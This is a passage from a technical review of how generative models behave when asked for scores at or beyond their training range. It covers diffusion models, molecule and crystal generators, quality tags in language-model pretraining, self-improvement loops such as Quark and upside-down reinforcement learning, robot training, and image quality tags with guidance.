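Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with $d = 16$ and 65,536 training designs. As the requested score increased, the average score at first rose almost in proportion, then fell as the designs left the surface. Scores in the simulated data have a standard deviation of 1, so the best training design would score about 4.3. In the theory, the penalty starts growing faster at a request of roughly 16, far above that. Extrapolation can go this far in the theory because the true score is linear,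 which a protein's stability may not be.

One test with images used a scoring network that happened to favour colourful scenes. As the requested score rose, the pictures became more colourful but lower in quality, and the generator's own reward model overestimated their true scores by a wider margin. Someone who checked only the predicted scores would have missed this exaggeration.

*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) derives a related bound for guided models that do not need a separately learned score function. This bound still depends on how far the request moves the generator from the data.

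### Requests for unusual molecules and materials

Recent work in chemistry mostly finds a gradual loss of accuracy outside the training range. *Symmetry-Aware Bayesian Flow Networks for Crystal Generation* (2025) requested crystals with the most common formation energy in the data (the energy needed to form a crystal from its elements), a rare one and one outside the range. As the requests moved away from the common values, the generated crystals' average energy was further from the target and their energies varied more. Even at −4 electronvolts per atom, where examples are scarce, some stable crystals had the requested energy. *Latent Flow Matching for Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) shows the same pattern in examples of molecules requested by weight or by tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water.

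*PolymerGPT* (2026) reports a milder effect. Its model generated about 50,000 polymers for each of six target glass-transition temperatures (the temperature at which a polymer changes from hard to rubbery). Some targets were outside the training range, and accuracy fell only modestly at the highest one. But a trained network estimated the polymers' glass-transition temperatures, and such networks can be unreliable for unusual materials. *Known Unknowns* (2025) tested methods for predicting the properties of materials outside their training range. On one dataset, their errors for bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, ranged from 46 to 151 gigapascals, compared with a bulk modulus of about 160 gigapascals for steel.

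*PropMolFlow* (2025) uses a more trustworthy check, a quantum-mechanical calculation called density functional theory. The model hit its target almost exactly for polarisability, which measures how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons. However, each target was the 99th percentile of the training data, so one training molecule in a hundred already had a higher value. The result shows that a model can meet rare requests within the range of its training data, and *PropMolFlow* warns that the data limit how far the model can extrapolate.

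A generator can also hit a target without improving the design. It can make a heavier molecule by adding atoms, for example, but a useful molecule has to combine good properties with stability. Antoniuk, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front*, compared several generators on a task of this kind. No single-pass generator produced molecules with properties beyond the training range, but a system that repeatedly ran new quantum-chemical simulations and retrained on the results exceeded it by up to 0.44 standard deviations. The researchers attribute the failures to both the generators and the networks that predict molecular properties, since a poor predictor can't identify an unusually good molecule.

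## Quality tags in the training of language models

Most text on the internet comes with no quality score, so developers who want to train a language model with quality labels have to base them on something else, such as the website that published the text or another model's judgment. They put each label before its text as a short tag and train the model as usual to predict the next word. The model learns what kind of text follows each tag. When they use the model, developers put the tag for the highest quality before the prompt.

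Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) set the pattern in *CTRL* by training a model on 140 GB of text in which every passage began with a "control code", such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. Given the same opening words about a neighbour, the model wrote a personal complaint with the relationship-advice code and described a threatened lawsuit with the legal-advice code.

### Sorting sentences into "good" and "bad"

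Most of CTRL's codes describe a type of text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used tags for quality instead, and only two of them. An automatic scorer gave each sentence or line of code $x$ a reward $R(x)$, and a threshold $t$ decided the tag:

$$\text{tag}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } R(x) \ge t \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

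They tried this on three tasks:

| Task | What the scorer measures | What counts as "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding offensive text | A classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence is toxic | A probability of at most 0.00056 |
| Protecting private information | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character | None found |
| Following PEP 8, a style guide for Python code | Violations per character | None found |

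For each task they trained a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then sampled 4,096 passages, starting each with the "good" tag. The average toxicity was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same amount of text without tags. They sampled both models at a temperature of 0.7, so temperature doesn't explain the difference.

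Every "good" sentence in the tagged model's training data had a toxicity of at most 0.00056, but the model's own passages still averaged about twice that. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers scored single sentences in training and whole passages in the test. A few very toxic passages could also account for the gap. If five of the 4,096 passages scored 0.9 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.0011.

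The words in the prompt can also weaken the tag's effect. An insulting prompt is evidence that more insults will follow, much as 20 random moves led Chess-GPT to predict weak play. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that produced offensive replies. Over ten rounds, the worst prompt for the ordinary model produced an average toxicity of 0.96, and the worst one for the tagged model produced 0.16.

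### Nothing above "good"

If the model learned its data perfectly and sampled at a temperature of 1, the text it wrote after "good" would score the same on average as the "good" sentences in training:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid R \ge t]$$

The tags "good" and "bad" are separate items in the model's vocabulary, like the rating groups in Maia-2, so a user can't ask for anything better than "good". In the face generator, the "smiling" label is a number, so a user could enter 3 even though the labels are only 0 or 1.

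The developer can raise the ceiling before training by choosing a stricter threshold. As an invented example, suppose the scores of a million sentences follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score of the "good" sentences is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid R \ge t] = \frac{\varphi(t)}{1-\Phi(t)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve at $t$ and $1-\Phi(t)$ is the share of sentences above it. The last column of the table assumes that the scorer is imperfect and that its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, which halves the average.

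| Share tagged "good" | Threshold | "Good" sentences | Their average score | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 200,000 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 10,000 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1,000 | 3.37 | 1.68 |
| The best sentence only | Just below the maximum | 1 | About 4.9 | About 2.4 |

Narrowing the "good" tag from the top half of the text to the top tenth more than doubles the average quality of the tagged text but leaves a fifth as many examples. At the extreme, only one sentence has the tag, and a perfect learner would repeat it. Sampling at a low temperature might still produce better text than the average "good" sentence by averaging out errors, as it did for ChessFormer, but that doesn't need a tag.

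For private information and Python style, Korbak and colleagues could not make the threshold stricter, because it was already zero violations per line. Asking for "good" code therefore meant asking for a perfect style score, but a line with a perfect score can still contain a bug.

In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) further trained a customer-service model only on replies that were similar enough to what a human agent had written. As they raised the similarity threshold, the model's replies improved and then got worse. At the strictest setting, only the human replies were left, and the model did about as well as it had before the extra training.

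Another way to raise the highest quality a model can produce is to add better text to its training data. The Quark method tries to do this by repeatedly sampling text from the model, relabelling it and retraining.

### Tagging compared with discarding the rest

A developer could instead discard everything below the threshold and train on the rest without tags. With unlimited data, this model would write the same text as a tagged model does after "good". Tagging can do better only if the "bad" text teaches the model something useful, as weaker players' games did in StarCraft II.

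The evidence from language is less clear. To train their filtered models, Korbak and colleagues discarded whole documents with low average rewards and repeated the remaining ones until the model had seen the same number of tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

| Training | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, private-information models |
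|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tagged | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtered | 71.0 | 71.4 |

These differences are small, given that restarting the fine-tuning typically changed an average by 0.5 to 0.9 points. The researchers also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, as a rough guide to general ability. By that measure, filtering harmed general ability more than any other method did in the tests on private information and Python code. Tagging gave the best combination of low toxicity and general ability.

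Filtering, however, produced the Python code with the fewest style violations. It also did better than tagging on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With 100 attempts at each problem, the filtered model matched the ordinary one, but the tagged model did not.

The timing of the tags also mattered. A model trained with tags throughout had a private-information score of 0.0013 (lower is better), while a model trained normally on half of the data and then fine-tuned with feedback on the other half had a score of 0.0018.

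Sodhi and colleagues compared tagging and discarding more directly, using the same replies for both. Their general method sorts scores into bins, gives each bin a tag and requests the top bin. In practice they had two tags, because their reward was 1 if a reply was similar enough to the human one and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of new replies that scored 1 after training on 20% or 80% of the available replies.

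| Conversations | Before | Best replies only, 20% | Tagged, 20% | Best replies only, 80% | Tagged, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail support | 27.6 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| Travel and restaurants | 13.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| Cinema tickets | 44.6 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 |

Tagging outperformed discarding replies by an average of 1.4 percentage points with the smaller share of the data and 0.4 points with the larger share. On retail support, the difference fell to 0.3 points with a model four times as large. The researchers attribute tagging's lead to the information lost when replies are discarded, a loss that matters less when there is plenty of data.

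Every tagged reply in the table was generated with a request for success, but at most 46% succeeded. A human agent could answer most customers in several reasonable ways, and the model has no information about which one the agent chose. In a separate test, people rated the tagged model's replies 2.85 out of 3 for relevance but only 2.36 for similarity to the human reply. The "success" tag partly reflected luck, as a high return does when a gamble pays off.

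### Labels with several levels

Finer labels let a user ask for the best texts in the higher-quality class instead of its average, but they don't always measure the quality of the text. Keskar and colleagues included the star rating in the tag for product reviews. After "Rating: 5.0" the model praised a hair product, and after "Rating: 1.0" it complained about a flimsy phone case. The stars describe the reviewer's opinion of the product, so a request for "Rating: 6.0" would probably produce more enthusiasm, not better writing, if it had any effect.

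StarCoder, a code model from 2023, has a similar problem. Some of its training files were tagged with their repository's number of stars, a measure of popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub. StarCoder's developers grouped the star counts into ranges, with no upper limit on the highest, so the top tag covers everything from fairly popular projects to the most famous ones.

SteerLM, a method for training chatbots, uses numbers for attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity. A user could enter a number above the top of the scale, but the result would be as uncertain as putting an unfamiliar rating in a prompt for UniMaia.

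*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of graded quality labels. A language model rated each document on its style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, and combined these ratings into one of five labels from "low" to "high". The researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, with labels on only the mathematics and code in its data. It averaged 48.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model trained without labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained with labels scored 50.2 and the one without scored 35.8.

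When testing the models, Cui and colleagues selected from the five labels, with the added option of no label for the ordinary model. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores can't show whether "high" was always better than "medium-high".

They also report that training with labels improves a model beyond the level at which ordinary training on the same data stops helping. That level could be well below the quality of the best documents. An ordinary model predicts text of every quality, so a model using a label to select the better part can outperform it without producing anything better than the data contain.

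One of their results suggests that good labels can't make up for a corpus from which a model has little left to learn. A stronger model, already trained on 18 trillion tokens, scored 92.1 on GSM8K and 77.6 on MATH, a harder set of problems. After further training on a mathematics corpus with quality labels, its scores fell to 87.5 and 69.6. Without labels, its GSM8K score fell further, to 78.3. The labels reduced the decline, but even with a choice of labels the model did worse than before it was trained on the corpus.

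Cui and colleagues also replaced the labels with short written critiques. In a model that already had some ordinary training, this raised the average score from 53.1 to 55.7. However, critiques in the prompt also raised the ordinary model's score from 46.8 to 49.6, although it had never seen any in training. Training with critiques therefore gained 6.1 points over the 49.6 baseline, and training with labels gained 6.3 over the 46.8 baseline, so the advantage of critiques may come from the prompts.

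In principle, a critique can describe better work than any in the training data. The researchers kept their critiques similar to those in the data by giving a language model examples of the training critiques and asking it to describe high-quality text in the same way.

Heavily curated data cause another problem, because nearly every document gets a similar score. For one such dataset, Cui and colleagues had the judge compare documents in pairs, with each document taking part in seven comparisons. They then calculated a score $s$ for each document by assuming that

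$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, so each document gets something like a chess rating. The method raised the average from 45.4 to 46.1. The researchers converted the ratings back into five labels before training, so a user still couldn't ask for a rating above the highest one.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores worked better than coarse ones. A model trained with fine-grained scores before each document needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Adding the quality score to a tag that already gave the web address produced no consistent gain. These results measure how quickly a model learns, not what it would write after an unusually high score.

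### Better learning or a better request

A quality tag can improve what the model learns during training, or it can lead the model to write better text when a user supplies the tag. Only the second gain could grow if the user asked for a higher label.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, separated the two. Their method, MeCo, puts a document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model can also work without one. They tested a 1.6-billion-parameter model on ten tasks, with and without an address that suited the task:

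| Training | No address in the prompt | Suitable address in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| MeCo | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Two-thirds of the total gain appeared without any tag in the prompt. An ordinary model needed 50% more data to reach 56.7. The remaining half a point, gained with a tag in the prompt, could be chance, since it comes from one training run and about 10,000 questions.

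Gao and colleagues then replaced each address with a random string and still got 56.7. A random string contains no information about quality, so the model must have benefited from knowing which documents belonged together. Discarding the lowest-rated 30% of documents instead of tagging gave 56.0. That comparison favours tagging, because the data had already passed through the same quality filter.

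Cui and colleagues found almost the reverse. When they left the quality label out of the prompt, their models did about as well as ordinary ones, so nearly all the gain came from including the label. The two methods differ in many ways, but a likely reason for the different results is that MeCo's last stage trains the model on untagged text. This may help the model use what it learned from tagged text when no tag is present.

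Without that stage, a model can come to depend on the tag. When Gao and colleagues kept the address on every document throughout training, the average score without an address in the prompt fell to 50.3, well below ordinary training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a similar weakness in models trained on artificial languages generated from known rules. Models trained with tags were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but they caught up when the prompt was longer. A developer who trains with quality tags may therefore have to supply one in the prompt, and a poor choice can lower the model's scores. On one set of common-sense questions, MeCo scored 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 with no address and 53.6 with the address of a forum known for offensive posts.

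Tags can also reduce harmful text when a model is generating output. Putting Wikipedia's web address before the prompt lowered the toxicity of an ordinary model's output and lowered that of MeCo's output further. Cui and colleagues mention a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues that combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rewritten documents and examples of refusals. If the finished model improved, it would be unclear how much the tags contributed, because the project made so many changes at once.

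Some of these tags were new to the models. Gao and colleagues made up addresses such as factquizmaster.com for their tests, and Keskar and colleagues invented news links in which the year determined whether the article was about Bush, Obama or Trump. An invented address can combine familiar words in a sensible way without signaling higher-quality text than any real address does. The year is an ordered label, like a rating, but the published examples stop at 2018, before the release of Keskar and colleagues' model.

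None of the experiments with "good" and "bad" tags, web addresses or the five quality labels tested a request for a level above the top of the training range. Cui and colleagues' labels would suit such a test because they are ordinary words. A researcher could remove every document labelled "high", train a model on the other four levels and then ask it for "high". The model would still have learned from its other training text that "high" ranks above "medium-high", but it could not have learned the rank of a special tag that appeared only on the removed documents.

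An independent judge would then compare the text with what the same model writes after "medium-high" at the same temperature. If the text is more technical and confident but contains more errors, the model has exaggerated the signs of quality.

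## Raising the range by sampling, scoring and retraining

The better text that would raise the ceiling of a "good" tag can come from the model itself, because its outputs vary and a few may beat the best examples it learned from. A developer finds those outputs, trains on them and asks again:

1. Train a model on examples labelled with their scores.
2. Request the highest score in the data, or slightly more, and sample many outputs.
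3. Score every output with a judge that ignores the request.
4. Add the outputs to the data, each labelled with the score it received.
5. Retrain the model and return to step 2.

Step 4 makes failures useful too. An output that scores 41 after a request for 60 becomes a correct training example for a score of 41.

In this invented example, the best score in the original data is 60 and the model produces five outputs per round. A real loop would need many more.

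| Round | Request | Scores of the outputs | Average | Best score in the data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 41, 52, 55, 58, 66 | 54.4 | 66 |
| 2 | 66 | 50, 57, 61, 64, 71 | 60.6 | 71 |
| 3 | 71 | 56, 60, 66, 69, 75 | 65.2 | 75 |

By the third round, the average output scored higher than anything in the original data. But no request was above the training range at the time, and the average output always scored 5 to 6 points below the request. The range rose because one output in each round happened to score higher than requested.

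### Agents that ask for their own best returns

*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) used this loop to train agents in simulated tasks. Unlike Decision Transformer, which learns from fixed recordings, these agents collect their own. They start with 30 to 50 episodes of random actions, then add 20 new episodes per round and keep only the best, at most a few hundred. Each request specifies a return and the number of steps in which to earn it.

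To set the next target $d^r$, the program takes a fixed number of the best episodes and calculates the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of their returns. It then picks a value at random between $M$ and $M+S$:

$$d^r \sim \mathcal{U}[M,\; M+S]$$

If the five best returns are 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220, $M$ is 200 and $S$ is about 14, so every target is below the best return. If they are 100, 200, 200, 200 and 200, $M$ is 180 and $S$ is 40, so half of the targets are above the best return. The rule therefore sets target returns near the top of the range and only sometimes above it.

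For a simulated swimming robot, the best settings chose the target from one episode, which makes $S$ zero, so every new episode began with a request for the best return so far. The agent still made steady progress, outperformed two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and matched a third. Requests above the range can hardly explain these results. During training the agent draws its actions at random from the network's probabilities, so some episodes turn out better than others, and the program keeps the better ones.

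Results on the other tasks varied. The method and the algorithms it was compared with all solved a moon-landing task. The method did better than the others at dodging fireballs in a video game, but it was much slower at balancing a double pendulum, and some of its 20 runs on that task never succeeded.

Srivastava and colleagues also varied the requested return after training. One moon-landing agent's returns closely tracked the requests, with a correlation of about 0.98. On a version of the task that gave the whole reward at the end, one agent followed the request, while another that differed only in its random seed earned more than 200 points for almost any request. In the fireball game, higher requests made the returns more varied without raising their average. The extra variation doesn't help someone who wants one good episode, but it helps the loop, which can keep the best episodes.

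Lucky returns are still a problem in this loop, because an episode that scored well by chance can enter the collection of best episodes and set the next target. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the agent can usually repeat a return it has achieved. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) studies a version in which the agent must reach a goal in a set number of steps, and reports that training can diverge when chance affects the outcome.

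### Text from the top fifth

For text, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) replaced scores with ranks. In two of its three tasks, GPT-2 continues 85,000 prompts, and an automatic scorer rates each continuation. A program sorts everything collected so far by score into five equal groups and gives each group its own tag. The model trains on all five groups, then writes the next batch prompted with the top group's tag.

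The top tag always marks the best fifth of the collection, but the collection improves during training, so the same tag comes to mean better text. When the task was to avoid toxic language, toxicity fell in every group, including the worst, as training went on.

The table compares Quark with GPT-2 before this training and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt.

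| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Turn positive after a negative prompt | Positive continuations (higher is better) | 0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Turn negative after a positive prompt | Positive continuations (lower is better) | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

The remaining task was to stop a smaller GPT-2 from repeating itself. Quark raised the model's score for varied wording from 0.04 to 0.35. An existing method that directly penalises repeated words reached 0.61, and the two methods combined reached 0.67.

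The same scorers supplied the training rewards for toxicity and sentiment and produced the results in the table, so the gains could partly reflect the scorers' quirks. Human raters also favored Quark, but less strongly. They compared pairs of continuations and judged Quark's less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2's in 7%, with no preference in the rest.

A model that chases a score can drift into unnatural text, so Lu and colleagues added a penalty. For a continuation $y$ of prompt $x$ with tag $r_k$, training maximises

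$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t}\sum_{w} p_0(w)\,\log\frac{p_0(w)}{p_\theta(w)}$$

where $p_0(w)$ and $p_\theta(w)$ are the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to word $w$ at position $t$. If the original model gives a word a probability of 20% and the new one only 1%, that word adds $0.2 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.6, to the inner sum. If the percentages are the other way round, the word contributes almost nothing. The penalty therefore mainly stops the model from abandoning words that it used to choose often.

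With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty had a modest effect. Lu and colleagues measured naturalness by perplexity, which is lower when a larger language model assigns the text a higher probability. On their validation prompts, perplexity was 12.7 with the penalty and 13.3 without it, and toxicity hardly changed. Higher values of $\beta$ gave more natural text but slightly more toxicity.

Another of their experiments shows how much repeating the loop adds. They took the most toxic of each prompt's 25 continuations and averaged its toxicity score over the prompts. The average was 0.527 for GPT-2. Training with tags reduced it to 0.291 when all the new samples came from the original GPT-2, and to 0.194 when they came from the retrained model with the top tag. The GPT-2 score comes from a different set of prompts, so the comparison is rough, but most of the improvement seems to have come from picking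 out text that GPT-2 could already write, and the rest from sampling from the improved model.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced π\*0.6, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model practises a task, learns from the results and tries again (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

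Its label describes a short stretch of movement rather than a whole attempt. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and a second network learns from their verdicts to estimate a value $V$, which is minus the number of steps left until success. Failed attempts get a large negative value. The advantage of an action at step $t$ compares the next 50 steps with what this network expected:

$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

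Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and the reward $r$ is −1 for each step that doesn't end the attempt. Suppose the network predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction.

The training prompt includes "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from each round's attempts count as positive. When the robot is put to work, the prompt always includes "Advantage: positive".

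Comparing an action with expectations also reduces the problem of luck. Take the earlier choice between a safe action that pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten. If agents choose each half the time, the average return is 3. The safe action always beats 3, but the gamble does so only one time in ten. With a threshold of zero, an agent asked for a positive advantage chooses the safe action with probability

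$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

A second round trained only on the new agent's attempts would raise this to 0.99.

Amin and colleagues tested the loop on physical robots:

| Task | New attempts per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without human help | 50% more items per hour after two rounds; success above 90% after one |
| Assembling boxes | 600, plus 360 in which a person could step in | Output per hour fell after one round, then reached double the starting level after two |
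| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 600, without human help | 97% success after two rounds |

The loop more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate in making espresso and folding varied laundry. One robot made coffee for 13 hours without a break.

In some tasks, people took over when the robot made a mistake, and the researchers labelled all these corrections "positive", so part of the gain on those tasks came from new human demonstrations. The T-shirt results involved no such corrections, so the robot's own attempts and people's verdicts on them were enough to produce the improvement.

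The label itself also helped. On the T-shirt and shorts task, the researchers trained on the same data with PPO and with a method that gives more weight to better actions, and neither improved much on the model from before the loop. Using guidance to amplify the effect of the "positive" label could exaggerate motions at high settings, making them overly aggressive. The researchers relied mainly on the threshold instead, which changes which examples are labeled "positive".

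*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to π\*0.6. The new model's prompts can state how long an episode lasts, how well the robot performs on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether it makes a mistake. The training data include poor demonstrations, failures and the attempts that π\*0.6 made while practising.

To get the best performance, the researchers request a quality of 5, no mistakes and a duration at the 15th percentile for the task. About one in seven recorded episodes was at least that fast, so the request is well within the training range. This single model roughly matched the separate versions of π\*0.6 trained for each task and completed more boxes and varied laundry per hour. Performance dropped on all four tasks when the researchers left out either the labels or the robots' own attempts.

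They also trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their laundry-folding data. Performance kept improving as worse examples were added if the data had labels, but could decline if it didn't, much as blending players of every level hurt the performance of AlphaStar's imitation agents.

### What the loop needs besides a label

The loop works only if the scorer can recognise an output that is better than the data. A video game calculates the return exactly, and a person can see whether a shirt is folded. But a loop that used ICE's scorer for its labels would have recorded no progress beyond that scorer's training range. Antoniuk and colleagues avoided this problem by running simulations for their molecules.

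The outputs also have to vary enough to include improvements. If each output has a probability $p$ of beating the current best, the chance that at least one of $n$ outputs does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 26% for 300 outputs and 95% for 3,000. When $p$ is zero, generating more outputs doesn't help. A low temperature may improve the average output but leave nothing new to select, so it is better suited to using the finished model than to searching for improvements. Srivastava and colleagues sampled their swimming robot's movements during training, but used the most probable movements when they tested it.

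Selecting too strictly can make the output less varied. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best fifth of the text, average worst-case toxicity fell further, from 0.194 to 0.115. But the share of distinct two-word sequences in the output dropped from 0.79 to 0.43, and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. Training on all five groups kept the poorer text as examples of what the lower tags mean.

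Errors in the scorer matter more in a loop than in a single request. A random error may promote one bad output, but later scores can correct it. A consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, rewards the same feature in every round. If the score is the sum of real quality and an irrelevant feature, and the two vary independently and by the same amount, half of the average gain in score from selection comes from the irrelevant feature. Retraining then carries that part of the gain into the next round.

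Quark's penalty limits how far such a bias can shift the model. Amin and colleagues instead start each round from the same pretrained model and train it on all the data for the task so far, which they found useful for avoiding drift. Neither measure corrects the scorer, but training the robots' value network on people's judgments of the latest attempts can. If the network overrates a clumsy way of folding, failed attempts can lower its estimate.

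### Selection or extrapolation

A model may far outperform its original data after repeated rounds of sampling, scoring and retraining. This improvement need not come from extrapolation, because each round adds information the network did not have, namely which of its outputs scored well. Using Quark, Lu and colleagues started from the same GPT-2 in two experiments and moved it towards positive text in one and negative text in the other, so the direction must have come from the scores.

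Quark's top tag, the "positive" label of π\*0.6 and the quality score of 5 for π0.7 all occur in the training data. Only upside-down reinforcement learning sometimes requests a higher return than the best so far, and its swimming robot improved without such requests.

Requests slightly above the range could still speed up the loop by making better outputs more likely. To test this, a researcher could freeze the network after any round and sample thousands of outputs at the highest label in the data and at several higher labels, keeping the temperature fixed. If the average score rises with the label, the network is extrapolating. If only the best scores rise because the outputs vary more, the scorer is still needed to pick out the better outputs.

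## Image generators and the exaggeration of quality markers

The quality labels for image generators come from people's opinions, or from networks trained to imitate those opinions, because a picture's quality can't be calculated the way a game player's strength or a reinforcement learning agent's total reward can. A sampling method called guidance lets users amplify a label's effect as much as they like.

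### Quality tags for pictures

People who use Stable Diffusion, a family of freely available image generators, often add "masterpiece" or "best quality" to their prompts. *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, by the developer of that generator of cartoon and animal characters, explains why this can work. Such words are common in captions, so CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, associates them with certain kinds of picture. But nobody assigned the words on a scale, and CLIP works poorly on less popular subjects, such as ponies.

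The developer wanted labels with a clearer meaning. Votes on image-sharing sites reflect content as well as quality, because users favour explicit pictures and certain characters. Scores also vary between sites, so 100 can mean the top 1% on one and the average on another. For version 6, the developer instead rated about 20,000 images by hand from 1 to 5, trained a scorer on those ratings and used it to label everything else. The best images got "score_9" in their captions, and slightly worse ones got "score_8".

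Pony Diffusion V6 is a further-trained version of the image generator that Podell, English and colleagues introduced in *SDXL* (2023). According to its developer's page, *Pony Diffusion V6*, its 2.6 million training images were ranked by "authors personal preferences". A user who adds the highest tag to a prompt is therefore requesting pictures that a scorer predicts one particular person will like.

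The tags also did not work as intended. The developer wanted users to be able to request anything above a given level, so the captions of the best images listed every level they had passed, from "score_9, score_8_up" down to "score_4_up". The model learned to associate good pictures with the whole string, and "score_9" alone has a much weaker effect. The developer noticed this when training was more than half finished.

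The highest rank in this scheme is "score_9", which covers everything from 90% up on the scorer's scale, so a request for "score_10" would be outside the training range.

In *Pony scoring system concerns*, shiboishi complains that the high tags give pictures a recognisable look, alter the shading and override the artist named in the prompt. Shiboishi adds that asking for "score_6" reduces the look but worsens the anatomy or composition. One user's forum post is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible. If the images that the developer rated highly shared a style as well as good anatomy, the model would have learned to associate the high tags with both. The developer also says that the tags carry some bias, and suggests trying prompts without them when using an add-on for a particular style or artist.

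### What the scorers reward

Other scorers have biases too. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is important because developers used it to filter the training images for Stable Diffusion (*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, 2026). *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited the predictor and found that an image was more likely to score at least 6.5 if its caption mentioned a woman, and less likely if it mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. In a small set of examples in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), the predictor gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots.

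Labels like these can still teach a generator something useful. *MIRO* (2025) describes a method that gives an image model scores for several kinds of quality during training and lets the user choose the scores afterwards. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) tested the method on a small model. The average aesthetic score of its pictures rose from 4.78 to 5.10, and its result on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, rose from 0.51 to 0.56. The GenEval gain is more convincing, because a model can't get the number of objects right just by adopting a preferred style. Neither result shows what the model would do if a user chose a score above its training range.

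### Going past the top label with guidance

Guidance needs a network that can make predictions both with and without the label, so developers leave the label out of some of the training examples. At each step from noise to picture, the program computes both predictions and moves along the line from one towards the other:

$$\text{guided} = \text{unconditional} + w\,(\text{conditional} - \text{unconditional})$$

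When $w$ is 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the label. When $w$ is 3, the program moves three times as far from the unlabelled prediction. Allie's encoding does similar arithmetic on the rating vector when someone requests 3500, and Karvonen's skill vector does it inside the network. Guidance applies the arithmetic to the outputs, so the network never receives an unfamiliar label.

Suppose each picture is a single number $x$. The unlabelled data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, written $N(0,1)$, and the pictures labelled "good" follow $N(1,1)$. What a diffusion model learns is equivalent to the slope of the logarithm of the density, which is $-x$ for the unlabelled data and $1-x$ for the labelled data. The guided slope is then

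$$-x + w\,[(1-x)-(-x)] = w - x$$

This is the slope for $N(w,1)$. At $w = 3$, the output centres on 3. Only about one in 44 labelled pictures and one in 740 unlabelled pictures exceed that value. If $x$ measures colour vividness, good pictures were slightly more vivid than average, and the guided ones are extremely vivid.

In terms of probabilities, guidance aims for a density proportional to

$$p(x \mid y)^{w}\; p(x)^{1-w}$$

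which also shows why variety can fall. Unlabelled data are usually more varied than data with a particular label. If their standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the amplified density at $w = 3$ centres on 1.2 and has a variance of 0.4, less than half that of the labelled data. It has moved only a little past the labelled average but has lost much of the variety.

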